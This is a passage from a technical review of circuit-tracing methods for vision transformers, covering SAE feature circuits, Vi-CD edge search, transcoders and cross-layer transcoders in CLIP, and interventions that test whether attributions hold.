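The causality scores are more modest. Ablating one layer of a circuit weakens its later features by about 54% on average, compared with 31–36% for random circuits. Cross-Layer Attribution, an older method for convolutional networks that the researchers re-implemented, does as well or slightly better on causality (57.2, 54.8 and 55.1%) but much worse on faithfulness (56.3, 41.3 and 36.7%). It selects features by their effect on the next layer, whether or not that effect reaches the output. A graph can therefore describe fairly well how features influence each other but miss much of what determines the prediction.

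None of the three measures tests an individual edge. Faithfulness and completeness depend only on which features are in the circuit, and causality is measured by removing all of a layer's circuit features together. Swapping two edges would leave every score the same. Testing an edge would require ablating one upstream feature, measuring the change in one downstream feature, and comparing that change with the estimate.

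### From green to Granny Smith

The paper's main example is a circuit in the supervised ViT-B/16 for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, with three features per layer. In layers 0 to 5, the circuit consists mainly of features for green. Detectors for round shapes appear in layer 6, and features for round fruit by layer 8. A feature that fires only on Granny Smiths appears in layer 9, persists to the last layer, and dominates the classification.

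This is a plausible account of how the model recognises the apple, but it is least certain at its most interesting step, from layer 8 to 9, where the Granny Smith feature appears. The researchers compared the edges with the cosine similarity between feature directions in neighbouring layers. In most layers, the strongest edges joined the features with the most similar directions, which suggests that the residual stream was simply carrying the green feature forward unchanged. The exceptions were the steps from layer 0 to 1, from 3 to 4, and from 8 to 9. The error node seems to contribute heavily to the first and last of these, so some of what produces the Granny Smith feature is in the part of the activation that the SAE failed to describe.

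Features appear to compose between layers 3 and 4, but the evidence is suggestive at best. Two layer-3 features have similar edges to one layer-4 feature, with cosine similarities of 0.44 and 0.48 to its direction. Their sum matches that direction better than either does alone, with a similarity of 0.62, but another layer-3 feature reaches 0.68 by itself.

The researchers can also explain a feature instead of a class by using that feature's activation as $m$. The circuit for a layer-3 detector of upward-bulging curves starts with colour-contrast features in layer 0. These feed a line detector in layer 1, which feeds a curve detector in layer 2. The layer-3 detector combines lines and curves. InceptionV1, a convolutional network with a very different design, has similar circuits from contrast to lines and from lines to curves. The researchers also found comparable circuits in DINOv2 and CLIP,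 so the pattern doesn't depend on one model or one kind of training.

Another circuit leads to a feature that fires on the left side of objects. Position detectors for small areas in layer 0 combine into a broader one in layer 1, which helps activate the feature in layer 3. Again, one of the inputs is an error node.

Some features appear in the circuits for more than one class. In DINOv2, the hare and goose circuits share three features, one each in layers 3, 4 and 5, that contribute to recognising an animal's eye. The researchers describe the layer-3 feature as the left side of the eye in the goose circuit, but as part of a general response to the eye's shape or texture in the hare circuit. A label based on one circuit may therefore be more specific than the feature itself.

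Circuits for different photographs of the same class overlap more in later layers than in early ones, while circuits for different classes overlap little throughout. The late layers of one photograph's circuit could thus help someone study the class, but the early layers may be mostly specific to that photograph. Late-layer features can still include shortcuts, such as graffiti, which is one of the three features leading to the class in the circuit for a freight car.

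### What the simplifications leave out

Averaging over tokens removes location. The apple's circuit contains features for green and round, but it doesn't show whether both were on the same object. A photograph with a green cushion beside a red apple could activate the same early features. The researchers argue that little is lost because neighbouring patches mostly duplicate each other. That seems reasonable for a single fruit filling the frame, but less so for a scene with several objects, or for features that fire far from their evidence.

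Summing over tokens can also hide an edge completely. If an upstream feature raises a downstream one at some tokens and suppresses it at others, the scores may cancel. The method also doesn't treat the class token separately, although many classifiers base their final prediction on it. The researchers suggest studying its interactions with other tokens in future work.

The second loss is the operation. Attention and MLP blocks affect the edge scores, because the gradients pass through them, but they have no nodes of their own. Since every block adds its output to the residual stream, the slope between two features at the same token has two parts. Leaving out the SAE's normalisation and assuming that the downstream feature stays active, it is

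$$\frac{\partial d}{\partial u} = e_d^\top v_u + e_d^\top J v_u$$

where $v_u$ is the upstream feature's direction, $e_d$ is the downstream feature's row of encoder weights, and $J$ is the combined slope of the attention and MLP blocks. The first part is there even if the blocks do nothing. It measures how far the downstream feature would fire on the upstream one's direction anyway. The second part is the computation. An edge from green to green may consist almost entirely of the first part, while an edge from line to curve should depend more on the second, but both appear as the same kind of arrow. Reporting the two parts separately would show which edges are merely copies.

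Attribution patching can include attention. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) uses it on a model that processes images and text to find which attention heads drive a given SAE feature. A head is one of the parallel units in an attention block, with its own attention weights. For features that represent spatial relations, a few heads, mostly in the middle layers, had high scores. For MLP blocks, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) and *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) use transcoders, the subject of the next section.

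### How accurate are the edges?

Research on language models gives two reasons to doubt edges estimated from gradients. The first concerns TopK SAEs, the type that the residual replacement model uses. For example, an SAE that keeps two features might have candidate scores of 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9. If ablating an upstream feature lowers the second score to 2.8, the second feature falls out of the top two and its activation goes to zero, while the third feature's activation rises from zero to 2.9. The gradient doesn't capture this switch because it is computed with the selected features held fixed, so it predicts only that the second feature drops from 3.0 to 2.8.

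Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, found in small language models that zeroing one feature changed which features the next layer's SAE selected in 74–89% of cases. For one pair of SAEs, the usual prediction of how the next layer's features would change had a median error of 0.739, where predicting no change would score 1. Selecting the top features again after applying the predicted changes cut the error to 0.121. For a pair of ReLU SAEs, which do not select top features, the usual prediction had an error of only 0.075.

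This may be less damaging for TopK circuits than it sounds, because better predictions of the features gave worse predictions of the output. In a test of subject–verb agreement, Li put the predicted feature activations back into the model. The mean error in the logit difference was 0.285 with reselection and 0.146 without it. When one feature replaces another in the top K, the SAE's reconstruction jumps more than the model's activation does, and a change in the reconstruction error cancels the excess. The usual edges may therefore predict poorly which features would switch on or off, but predict the effect on the output better than reselection does. In images, summing over hundreds of tokens may also smooth out the jumps. The causality test includes these jumps because it ablates features in the running model, and they could be one reason why its scores are modest.

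The second problem is curvature. If an output equals $a^2$ and $a$ drops from 3 to 0, the output falls by 9. The slope at 3 is 6, so a straight-line estimate gives a fall of 18. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor series:

$$\Delta m \approx g^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the change in the activation, $g$ the gradient and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives. In the example, the extra term is ½ × 2 × 9 = 9, which turns −18 into the correct −9. The correction takes one more backward pass. An extra term that is large relative to the first estimate also suggests that the first estimate is unreliable.

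Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from nonlinear steps between the component and the output. The curvature at the component was almost unrelated to the error. On an eight-billion-parameter language model, a five-step version of the correction reduced the error by up to 82%. LibraGrad doesn't estimate curvature, so it may leave this error in place. A vision circuit could use both LibraGrad and the second-order correction, but Zhang and Wang didn't test the correction on SAE features, whose encoders add another nonlinear step.

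### Linking concepts one pair of layers at a time

Kim and colleagues build a different kind of graph, the Interlayer Concept Graph, as part of the framework that maps each feature back to the image. Its nodes are concepts found by clustering, rather than SAE features. The researchers cluster each layer's activation vectors with a version of k-means, take the cluster centres as the concepts, and describe each vector as a sparse combination of them.

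They chose clusters because these reconstructed ResNet-50's activations better than their SAEs did in six of the eight layers compared. But in those six layers, the SAEs' error vectors were 1.25 to 1.90 times as long as the activation vectors. Replacing every activation with zeros would give a ratio of 1, so these SAEs did worse than outputting zeros, and the comparison is weak evidence about well-trained SAEs.

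To score an edge, the researchers cut out the part of the network between two layers, $a$ and $b$. They feed it the layer-$a$ activations as rebuilt from the concepts, and measure how well the result matches a concept $v_t$ in layer $b$:

$$S = \sum_i u_{it}\,\cos(\tilde{x}_i, v_t)$$

Here $\tilde{x}_i$ is the resulting vector at position $i$, and $u_{it}$ is how strongly the target concept is present there. They use Integrated Gradients to divide $S$ among the layer-$a$ concepts, then sum each concept's share over all positions.

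Unlike an edge in the residual replacement model, this score doesn't depend on the class. It shows how much one concept helps to form another, even if the second concept then has no effect on the prediction. To keep the graph relevant to the class, the researchers include only the concepts that contribute most to it. Each concept also has a map of the image regions that provided evidence for it, but the edges are still sums over the image.

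Kim and colleagues tested the edges by deleting or restoring a concept's supposed causes in order of importance and measuring how well the next layer still matched the concept. Of the ranking methods they compared, Integrated Gradients worked best. Restoring only the helpful causes sometimes produced a better match than restoring all of them, because some concepts work against the target. This test comes closer to checking individual edges than the residual replacement model's measures do, but it covered 100 images and only one model, the convolutional network ResNet-50. For vision transformers, the evidence consists of example graphs.

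The graphs look most useful for explaining mistakes. For one photograph of a tiger cat that ResNet-50 classified as a boxer dog, the graph showed two competing routes. One led from the lower half of the picture, through features for striped legs and faces, to the cat classes. The other led from the upper half to the boxer class. A saliency map for "boxer" could also have highlighted the upper half, but it wouldn't have shown that the evidence for a cat was intact but outweighed.

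### Finding the wiring without a dictionary

Unlike the residual replacement model, Vi-CD records the blocks that pass information on, but it has no features. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) treat each attention head and each MLP block as a node. Because every block adds its output to the residual stream, the input to any later block is a sum of earlier outputs, and each term of the sum is an edge. All the heads in a layer share one input node, which keeps the graph small, with about 2,000 edges for a Base-size model.

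The method needs a version of each image without the object. The researchers cut the object out and use an image generator to fill the hole with plausible background, which avoids the strange inputs that blank patches create. They then go through the edges one at a time. For an edge from $u$ to $v$, they replace what $v$ receives from $u$ with what it would have received from the image without the object. If this barely changes the target logit difference, they leave the edge replaced and move on. In the final circuit, the input to $v$ is

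$$\text{in}_v = \sum_{u}\Big(i_{uv}\, r_u(x) + (1 - i_{uv})\, r_u(\tilde{x})\Big)$$

where $r_u$ is the output of block $u$, $x$ is the original image, $\tilde{x}$ is the one without the object, and $i_{uv}$ is 1 for edges in the circuit and 0 for the rest. Each circuit is for a whole class and uses 128 photographs.

On a supervised ViT-B, circuits with fewer than 10% of the edges recognized their class almost perfectly. They were about ten times as sparse as equally accurate circuits from EAP-IG, a method that estimates edges with Integrated Gradients. Similar classes shared more edges. The circuit for one breed of corgi overlapped most with the circuit for the other, and the circuit for revolvers overlapped most with those for rifles.

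The search can find different circuits for the same class. Żukowska and colleagues repeated it 20 times per class with different photographs, and any two circuits shared 60 to 80% of the edges that appeared in either one. Edges from attention heads were the least stable. The researchers attribute the variation to redundancy in the model. If two heads do the same job, the search can remove whichever it tests first, and the other then becomes essential. Some of the variation must also come from the choice of photographs, because the circuits agreed more as the number of photographs rose from 8 to 128.

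To test whether the circuits are useful, the researchers looked for the edges that let written words mislead OpenCLIP. They then removed the effect of the text from the outputs of the blocks on those edges. With large text on the image, the share of pictures that the model labelled with the written word fell from 39.1% to 2.8%. The researchers had set the intervention's strength to cut this share by 90%, so a large drop was expected. The changes in accuracy are more informative. Accuracy fell only from 57.0% to 55.8% on clean images and rose from 34.7% to 50.0% on the images with text. Intervening on the same number of edges outside the circuit didn't reduce the mislabelling until it badly damaged the model.

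A Vi-CD edge can show that a head in layer 5 sends something important to an MLP block in layer 8, but not whether that information represents greenness or roundness. Vi-CD also compares a photograph with an edited version that has the same background, so its search will mostly miss edges that carry background evidence. This makes it a poor tool for finding out whether a classifier recognises tennis rackets by the court. The residual replacement model compares features with their typical values across the dataset, so the court can appear in its circuits.

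Uncorrected gradients failed on vision transformers in both studies. In the Vi-CD comparison, ordinary attribution patching of edges did little better than removing edges at random on the supervised model, just as naive neuron circuits did no better than random ones in the table above. Vi-CD avoids the problem by testing every edge in the running model, which takes much more computation. The residual replacement model uses corrected gradients instead. Żukowska and colleagues didn't compare Vi-CD with a corrected-gradient baseline, so a search using corrected gradients might find circuits about as sparse with much less computation.

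## What do transcoders add to tracing circuits?

A transcoder is a sparse network that predicts an MLP block's output from its input. If it is accurate enough, researchers can put it in the block's place and trace influence from feature to feature through fixed weights. In CLIP, this replacement barely lowers accuracy when it covers only the class token or the late layers, but lowers it by up to about 20 percentage points when it covers every token and layer. Researchers usually hold attention patterns fixed when they graph these influences, so the graphs don't explain how those patterns arise. A transcoder can also produce the right output by computing it differently from the model.

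### Predicting an output instead of rebuilding an activation

SAEs on either side of an MLP block describe what a token contains before and after it, but not how the block turned one into the other. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain that this is hard to work out because an SAE feature is usually a mixture of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so its effect on a later feature depends on whatever else the token contains. Researchers can measure the effect on one input, but it may differ on another. For example, a test might show that a feature for Polish surnames activated some later feature, but not whether English surnames would activate it too or whether Polish ones always do.

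A transcoder has almost the same equations as an SAE. If $x$ is the input to the MLP block, then

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

and training minimises

$$\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z(x) \rVert_1$$

An SAE's loss would compare the output with $x$ itself. Because the transcoder's target is $\text{MLP}(x)$, its features stand in for the block's computation, and the block's own neurons drop out of the graph. What remains between a feature in one block and a feature in a later block is the residual stream, which only adds things up. The direct contribution of feature $i$ to feature $j$ at the same token is therefore

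$$z_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

where $d_i$ is the direction that feature $i$ adds to the residual stream and $e_j$ is feature $j$'s row of encoder weights. Suppose a feature for thin shapes has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and a later bill feature has the encoder weights (0.5, 0.25). Their dot product is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. In a photograph where the thin-shape feature has an activation of 2.0, it contributes 1.0 to the bill feature, and where it has an activation of 0.4, it contributes 0.2. The 0.5 comes from the weights alone, so it is the same for every image.

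The formula gives the contribution to the bill feature's input before ReLU, so the feature may still not fire. It covers only the direct route, not routes through attention or other features. It also treats LayerNorm as multiplication by a constant, although the multiplier differs between tokens.

Transcoder features seem no harder to understand than SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues rated 50 of each from a language model without knowing which were which, and found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features.

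It is less clear whether circuit tracing needs a new dictionary. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tested a simpler method on the language model Gemma 3 4B. The method keeps only some of an MLP block's own neurons and corrects their output with one trained linear map. It changed the model's predictions less than transcoders did, even though it reconstructed the block's output less accurately. The researchers describe many transcoder features as "neurons in disguise".

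### Letting a feature write to later layers

If several MLP blocks in a row build up the same concept, per-layer transcoders will tend to have a near-copy of it in each layer, which clutters the graph. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, address this with cross-layer transcoders. Each feature takes its input at one layer but can add to the predicted output of that layer's MLP block and every later one:

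$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the input at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ the feature activations, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ the prediction of the MLP output $y^\ell$. A 12-layer model needs 78 decoder matrices instead of 12. Ameisen and colleagues train all the layers together by minimising

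$$\sum_{\ell}\lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\rVert\,a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

where $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is one long vector that joins all of feature $i$'s decoder directions, and $c$ controls how quickly the penalty levels off.

Replacing every MLP block in this way gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer language model, Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones. To study a particular prompt, they add the transcoder's error back at every layer and token, and fix the attention weights and normalisation at their original values. Adding the errors back guarantees that the output matches the original's, so the match is no evidence that the features work the way the model does. To test that, researchers have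 to change some features and check whether both models respond alike.

### Replacing CLIP's MLP blocks

*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* tests the method on two Base-size CLIP models, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16. The researchers trained separate transcoders on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), COCO and ImageNet-100 (100 of ImageNet's classes). Averaged over layers, the transcoders explained about 85–95% of the variance in the MLP outputs. They explained the least in the middle layers. In ViT-B/32 on CIFAR-100, for example, the best type of transcoder explained about 86% around layers 7 to 9, counting from 0, and at least 96% in the first and last layers.

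The researchers then replaced MLP blocks in a cascade, where each transcoder works on tokens altered by earlier transcoders, so errors can build up. The table gives CLIP's percentage accuracy with transcoders that keep the 128 largest positive activations per token at each layer.

| Dataset | Model | Original | Class token only, all layers | All tokens, last five layers | All tokens, all layers |
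|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | B/32 | 61.65 | 61.74 | 62.08 | 51.12 |
| CIFAR-100 | B/16 | 65.97 | 65.92 | 65.56 | 58.82 |
| COCO | B/32 | 43.12 | 43.36 | 43.10 | 39.12 |
| COCO | B/16 | 43.56 | 43.62 | 43.58 | 42.08 |
| ImageNet-100 | B/32 | 80.42 | 80.86 | 80.44 | 68.90 |
| ImageNet-100 | B/16 | 84.34 | 84.02 | 84.32 | 80.94 |

The class-token result is less impressive than it looks, because the other 49 of ViT-B/32's 50 tokens still pass through their original MLP blocks. Attention then carries accurate information from those tokens to the class token. Replacing the class token's MLP outputs with their average would show how much those outputs matter.

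Late layers are also a fairly easy test, because errors have few layers left to accumulate in and the last block's patch outputs can't affect CLIP's answer.

When every MLP was replaced with a transcoder, ViT-B/16 lost less accuracy than ViT-B/32. The researchers suggest that ViT-B/16's smaller patches leave less information in each token, which makes the MLP outputs easier to predict. On ImageNet-100, ViT-B/16 kept 83.1% accuracy with JumpReLU transcoders but only 70.8% with transcoders that keep the largest activations of either sign. With the second type, ViT-B/32 fell from 80.4% to 60.3%, the largest loss in the study. JumpReLU doesn't fix the number of active features, so the two types may not have been compared at equal sparsity.

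Cross-layer transcoders were no more accurate than per-layer ones. With everything replaced in ViT-B/32, the per-layer version scored slightly higher on all three datasets (70.10% against 68.90% on ImageNet-100, for instance). The reason to use the cross-layer design is therefore that it helps show how layers depend on each other.

### Which layers get the credit?

Since the predicted output at layer $j$ is a sum of contributions $c_{i\to j}$ from layer $j$ and the layers before it, the researchers can score each source layer $i$ by how much of the total it supplies:

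$$C_{i\to j} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\langle c_{i\to j}^{(t)},\,\hat{y}_j^{(t)}\rangle}{\lVert \hat{y}_j^{(t)}\rVert^2}\right]$$

The average is over images and the $T$ tokens. If one layer contributes (3, 0) and another (1, 2), the total is (4, 2), whose squared length is 20. The layers score 12/20 = 0.6 and 8/20 = 0.4. Scores for one target always add to 1, though some can be negative.

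A layer with a low score can still be important. If the contributions were (5, 0) and (−1, 2), the total would again be (4, 2), but the scores would be 1 and 0. The layer that scores 0 supplies all of the second number in the total, which might be the one that separates two classes.

In ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-100, patch tokens got most of each MLP output from features in the same layer, with a little from neighbouring layers and from layer 0. The class token drew on many layers. For its final MLP output, several early layers scored at least as high as the last. The researchers suggest that this spread makes the class token less sensitive to errors in any one layer, and so easier to replace.

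Some of the credit in early layers could come from the part of an MLP's output that is the same for every image. These transcoders have no bias terms, so their features have to supply that constant part too. The class token starts out identical in every image, so its early features are well suited to this. Subtracting the average output before scoring would remove this effect.

To test the scores, the researchers replaced the last MLP block's output in ViT-B/32 with the transcoder's prediction, then removed some layers' contributions. They ranked the layers separately for each image. These are the accuracies when the replacement applied to the class token:

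| Dataset | All 12 layers | Without the top layer | Top 4 layers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.31 | 59.91 | 60.72 |
| COCO | 43.26 | 42.78 | 43.00 |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.54 | 74.86 | 80.48 |

On ImageNet-100, keeping four layers recovers nearly all the accuracy, and removing the top layer lowers it by almost six points. The pattern is weaker on the other datasets. Removing a random layer, or keeping four random ones, would be a useful comparison. The test also covers only one MLP output, while the other eleven blocks work as usual.

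These results assign credit to whole layers, not single features. A score of 0.3 for layer 2 could come from a feature for fur, one for blue backgrounds, or many others. The same equations could break the score down by feature, but the study doesn't build a feature circuit.

### Circuits for abstract concepts

Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, trace individual features to learn how a vision transformer recognises an icon for something that has no appearance of its own, such as "angry". They hypothesise that the model uses metonymy, in which one thing stands for another that people associate with it. For example, fire and an upset face might lead the model to "angry".

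They collected 269,610 icons for 1,355 abstract concepts and trained per-layer transcoders on a CLIP ViT-B/32 and a Base-size DINOv2. Replacing all 12 MLP blocks in CLIP lowered its accuracy on the icons from 74.3% to 72.9%. The loss is much smaller than in most of the full replacements above, but these transcoders keep 1,024 features active per token instead of 128, and 1,024 is more than the 768 numbers in the token.

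For each icon, Ding and colleagues average activations over patches, compute the edges between features, and keep only the positive ones. They then pass credit, which they call MassFlow, backwards from the concept's logit:

$$\text{MF}(s) = \sum_{t}\frac{A_{s\to t}}{\sum_{s'}A_{s'\to t}}\,\text{MF}(t)$$

$A_{s\to t}$ is the edge from $s$ to $t$. The logit has a MassFlow of 1. If it has an edge of 3 from a fire feature and an edge of 1 from a face feature, their MassFlows are 0.75 and 0.25. If an orange feature supplies half of the fire feature's positive input and all of the face feature's, its MassFlow is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.25 = 0.625.

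The circuits had 162 features on average. MassFlow was highest in layers 0–1 and 4–5 and fell sharply after layer 6. Features for colours and simple shapes dominated at every depth, but the share for objects, abstract ideas and text grew in later layers. When an icon spelled out the concept's name, CLIP had a separate route from simple visual features to text features. This route was much weaker in DINOv2, which learned without captions.

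Part of the early peak would appear even if every layer mattered equally, because early features can feed all later layers. If each node's credit were split evenly among the earlier layers and the embedding, layer 0 would receive 0.5 and layer 11 only 0.08. This does not explain the second peak, at layers 4–5.

The feature labels are a bigger problem. Ding and colleagues label a feature by correlating its activation with words that a language model assigned to the icons, then drop any word that doesn't apply to the icon in question. A circuit for a burning face will therefore seem to run through features for fire, faces or something else in the picture, regardless of what those features respond to in other images.

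Human annotators checked 300 links between high-MassFlow labels and concepts. Where a majority agreed, they judged 45.6% of the links to be metonymic and 74.6% to be specific to the concept in some way, compared with 22.9% for links to the wrong concept. But icons for "angry" mostly contain things associated with anger, so annotators might link a random word from the same icon to the concept nearly as often. Comparing high- and low-MassFlow words from the same icon would be fairer.

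The interventions are better evidence that the circuits matter. Adding strong noise to features that carried half the MassFlow cut the probability of the correct concept by a factor of about seven or more, while the same noise on random features had hardly any effect. However, nearly restoring the logit required keeping 3–4% of the strongly active features outside the circuit as well as the circuit itself. The test also can't show that a feature stands for fire, because the noise doesn't depend on the labels.

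Ding and colleagues also found almost no correlation (about 0.07) between a word's MassFlow and how strongly it is associated with the concept in CLIP's training captions. They conclude that the circuits don't simply reflect which words appear together. That may be right, but unreliable labels would also produce a low correlation.

### Tracing a vision-language model

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* keeps a separate node for each feature at each token, so its graphs preserve position. It studies Gemma-3-4B, in which a vision transformer divides the image into 4,096 patches and pools them into 256 image tokens. A 34-layer language model then processes these tokens together with the text. The transcoders, which keep 48 features active per token, are only in the language model, so the circuits start at the vision transformer's output.

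The nodes of the graph are the input tokens, the active features, the transcoders' errors and the possible next words. The edge from a feature $s$ to a feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\; d_s^{\top} J\, e_t$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $J$ describes how the residual connections and the fixed attention weights carry information from one place to the other. In a text-only language model, information can move only from earlier tokens to later ones. Gemma's image tokens exchange information in both directions, so the researchers had to allow edges both ways between them.

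They keep enough nodes to account for 80% of the total influence on the output, and enough edges to account for 98%. Fewer than 2,000 features usually remain. Building a graph for a simple question takes 20 minutes on one H100, a data-centre graphics card. Collecting the example images needed to interpret about 1,000 features takes another 20 GPU hours, and people then group the features by hand.

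Among the circuits they describe:

- Given a picture of Mars, the model activated visual features for space shuttles, although neither the image nor the prompt mentioned one.
- Given a picture of the sum 1 + 2, the middle layers activated visual features for the numeral 3.
- Given a hand with six fingers, features for a normal hand seemed to strengthen the "five" circuit and drown out the features for six.
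- Features that combined the look of a thing with its meaning appeared only from about layer 20.

As a causal check, the researchers gave the model a picture of Mars with the prompt "This is the planet". They suppressed the Mars features in the middle layers and switched on the Earth features from another circuit. Later features and the final answer changed to Earth. This is good evidence that the features have the expected effect, but the researchers judged the results by inspection. They also ran the test on the model with transcoders in place, so Gemma itself might respond differently. The explanation of the six-finger mistake is more tentative.

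It is also hard to tell which part of the image a feature responds to. The researchers use the vision transformer's attention maps for this, but say the maps sometimes miss the relevant region. They also often found many near-duplicate visual features in one graph, and suggest that cross-layer transcoders might help.

### Attention is usually taken as given

Transcoders replace only MLP blocks, so information that moves between tokens still travels through attention. Dunefsky and colleagues calculate what a head carries from token $s$ to feature $j$ at token $t$ as

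$$\alpha_{ts}\,\big(e_j \cdot W_{OV}\,x_s\big)$$

Here $\alpha_{ts}$ is the attention weight, and the matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what the head copies from $x_s$, the vector at token $s$. In the kingfisher photograph, suppose the attention weight from the water token to the bill token is 0.3, and the term in brackets is 4. The bill token then contributes $0.3 \times 4 = 1.2$ to the feature at the water token.

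The graph treats the attention weight of 0.3 as a constant. It shows what moved from the bill to the water but not why, a limitation Ameisen and colleagues point out in their own method. The water token might attend to the bill because of features for rivers. If removing those features reduced the weight to 0.1, the contribution would fall to 0.4, but the graph would predict no change through the attention weight.

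Omitting attention matters in images because late features can depend on evidence that attention brought from other tokens. The CLIP replacement study leaves attention to future work. Ding and colleagues justify their edges with the direct route through the residual stream at one token, but CLIP's answer comes from the class token, which patch features can affect only through attention.

### Can a transcoder skip steps that the model takes?

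A transcoder imitates a computation, whereas an SAE only describes an activation, so a transcoder can give the right output by a different method from the original network's. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) demonstrates this with a network that takes the absolute value of each number in a list. One list, with 1 in its first three places and 0 elsewhere, appears repeatedly in the training data. A faithful transcoder would need three active features for this list, one for each 1. The trained transcoder instead learned a single feature that recognises the whole list and outputs it, which is sparser but matches no mechanism in the original network. Training the transcoder to match the network's slopes as well as its outputs removed the memorised feature in this example.

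Each per-layer transcoder predicts its block's true output from the true input, so any error it makes is confined to that block. Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom because one feature can write to several layers. Suppose a model detects a long bill in layer 3 and uses it to detect a kingfisher in layer 6. A cross-layer transcoder could have a layer-1 feature for some combination of colours and edges that writes "bill" to layer 3 and "kingfisher" to layer 6. The graph would then show two parallel one-step routes, and the bill would seem to play no part in recognising the bird.

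The sparsity penalty can be lower for one feature that writes to several layers than for separate features that each write to one. The penalty uses the length of all of a feature's decoder directions joined into one vector, so a feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of √4 = 2. Four separate features that each write a vector of length 1 to one layer have a total length of 4.

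*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows the failure in a small Boolean model whose true circuit the researchers knew. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the model's behaviour but replaced its multi-step circuit with a sum of single steps. In real language models, per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes led to sharply different explanations of the same behaviour. This evidence is preliminary because nobody knows the true circuits in those models, so the per-layer explanation could be the wrong one.

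A shortcut can mislead even if it usually predicts what the model does, because it may fail on unusual images. If the kingfisher's bill were hidden, the shortcut would predict no change in the kingfisher feature, but the model might no longer recognise the bird.

Later work on the language model Qwen3-8B fits the objection. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let a transcoder distribute 360 active features per token among 36 layers. Layer 3 received 13.8 features, although its output was easy to reconstruct, and the last layer received 0.9. They give the same reason, that early features can write to all later layers with little drawback. Their method increased the share of influence that passes through features instead of errors, but a shortcut made of features would count fully towards that share.

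The same doubt applies to the finding that CLIP's class token draws on many layers. The version with 128 features per layer can still use early features to predict late outputs without using additional features, even though it can't save features by leaving late layers empty. CLIP's last MLP block computes its output only from the token it receives at that layer. The transcoder's ability to use earlier layers can't be the whole explanation, because it had the same ability for patch tokens, and they still drew mainly on their own layer. A direct test would remove an early feature's direction from the class token in the original model, hold the outputs of the blocks in between fixed, and check whether the last block's output changes as the transcoder predicts.

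## Do interventions confirm what the attributions say?

In published experiments, interventions usually confirm the direction of an attribution. When researchers suppress a feature that seems to support a class, the model's prediction tends to shift away from that class. The experiments rarely test whether the size of the effect matches the attribution, and researchers picked some of the most striking examples by hand.

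An attribution implies a prediction about what an intervention would do. In the kingfisher photograph, the bill feature's contribution of +0.22 implies that setting the feature to zero would lower the score from 4.4 to about 4.18. Its effective receptive field implies that covering the bill would weaken the feature. Researchers can test the first prediction by editing the model's activations and the second by editing the image.

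Editing the activations shows whether later layers use a feature, but not whether the feature's label is right. If the "bill" feature really responded to any thin diagonal line, setting it to zero would lower the score by the same amount. Editing the image shows whether a visible property matters, but painting out the bill could change hundreds of features, so it doesn't show which of them carry the effect. A researcher could connect the two tests by painting out the bill while holding the bill feature at its original activation. If the score then barely fell, the feature would account for most of the bill's effect.

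### Taking the blue out of a blue jay

Stevens and colleagues built a tool for testing features on single photographs. The user selects some patches, such as those on a blue jay's wing. The tool adds up each feature's activations over these patches and shows example photographs for the strongest features, so the user can guess what each one responds to. The user then changes a feature's activation and compares the model's output before and after.

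The edit replaces the feature activations $f$ with altered ones, $f'$, and adds the original reconstruction error back in:

$$x' = W_{\text{dec}}f' + b_{\text{dec}} + (x - \hat{x}) = x + W_{\text{dec}}(f' - f)$$

Everything except the altered feature cancels out, so the token moves only along that feature's direction. Without the error term, the SAE's reconstruction error would also change the output.

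For birds, the researchers used an SAE with 24,576 features at layer 11 of a CLIP ViT-B/16. A linear classifier on CLIP's class token chose between 200 species. They give four examples:

| Bird in the photograph | Suppressed feature | New prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Blue jay | Blue feathers | Clark's nutcracker |
| Tropical kingbird | Yellow feathers | Gray kingbird |
| Canada warbler | Black necklace | Wilson's warbler |
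| Purple finch | Red feathers | Field sparrow |

Each newly predicted species resembles the original but lacks the suppressed marking. This is more informative than a lower score for "blue jay" would be, because the prediction could have changed to any of 199 other species, most of which would not fit that description.

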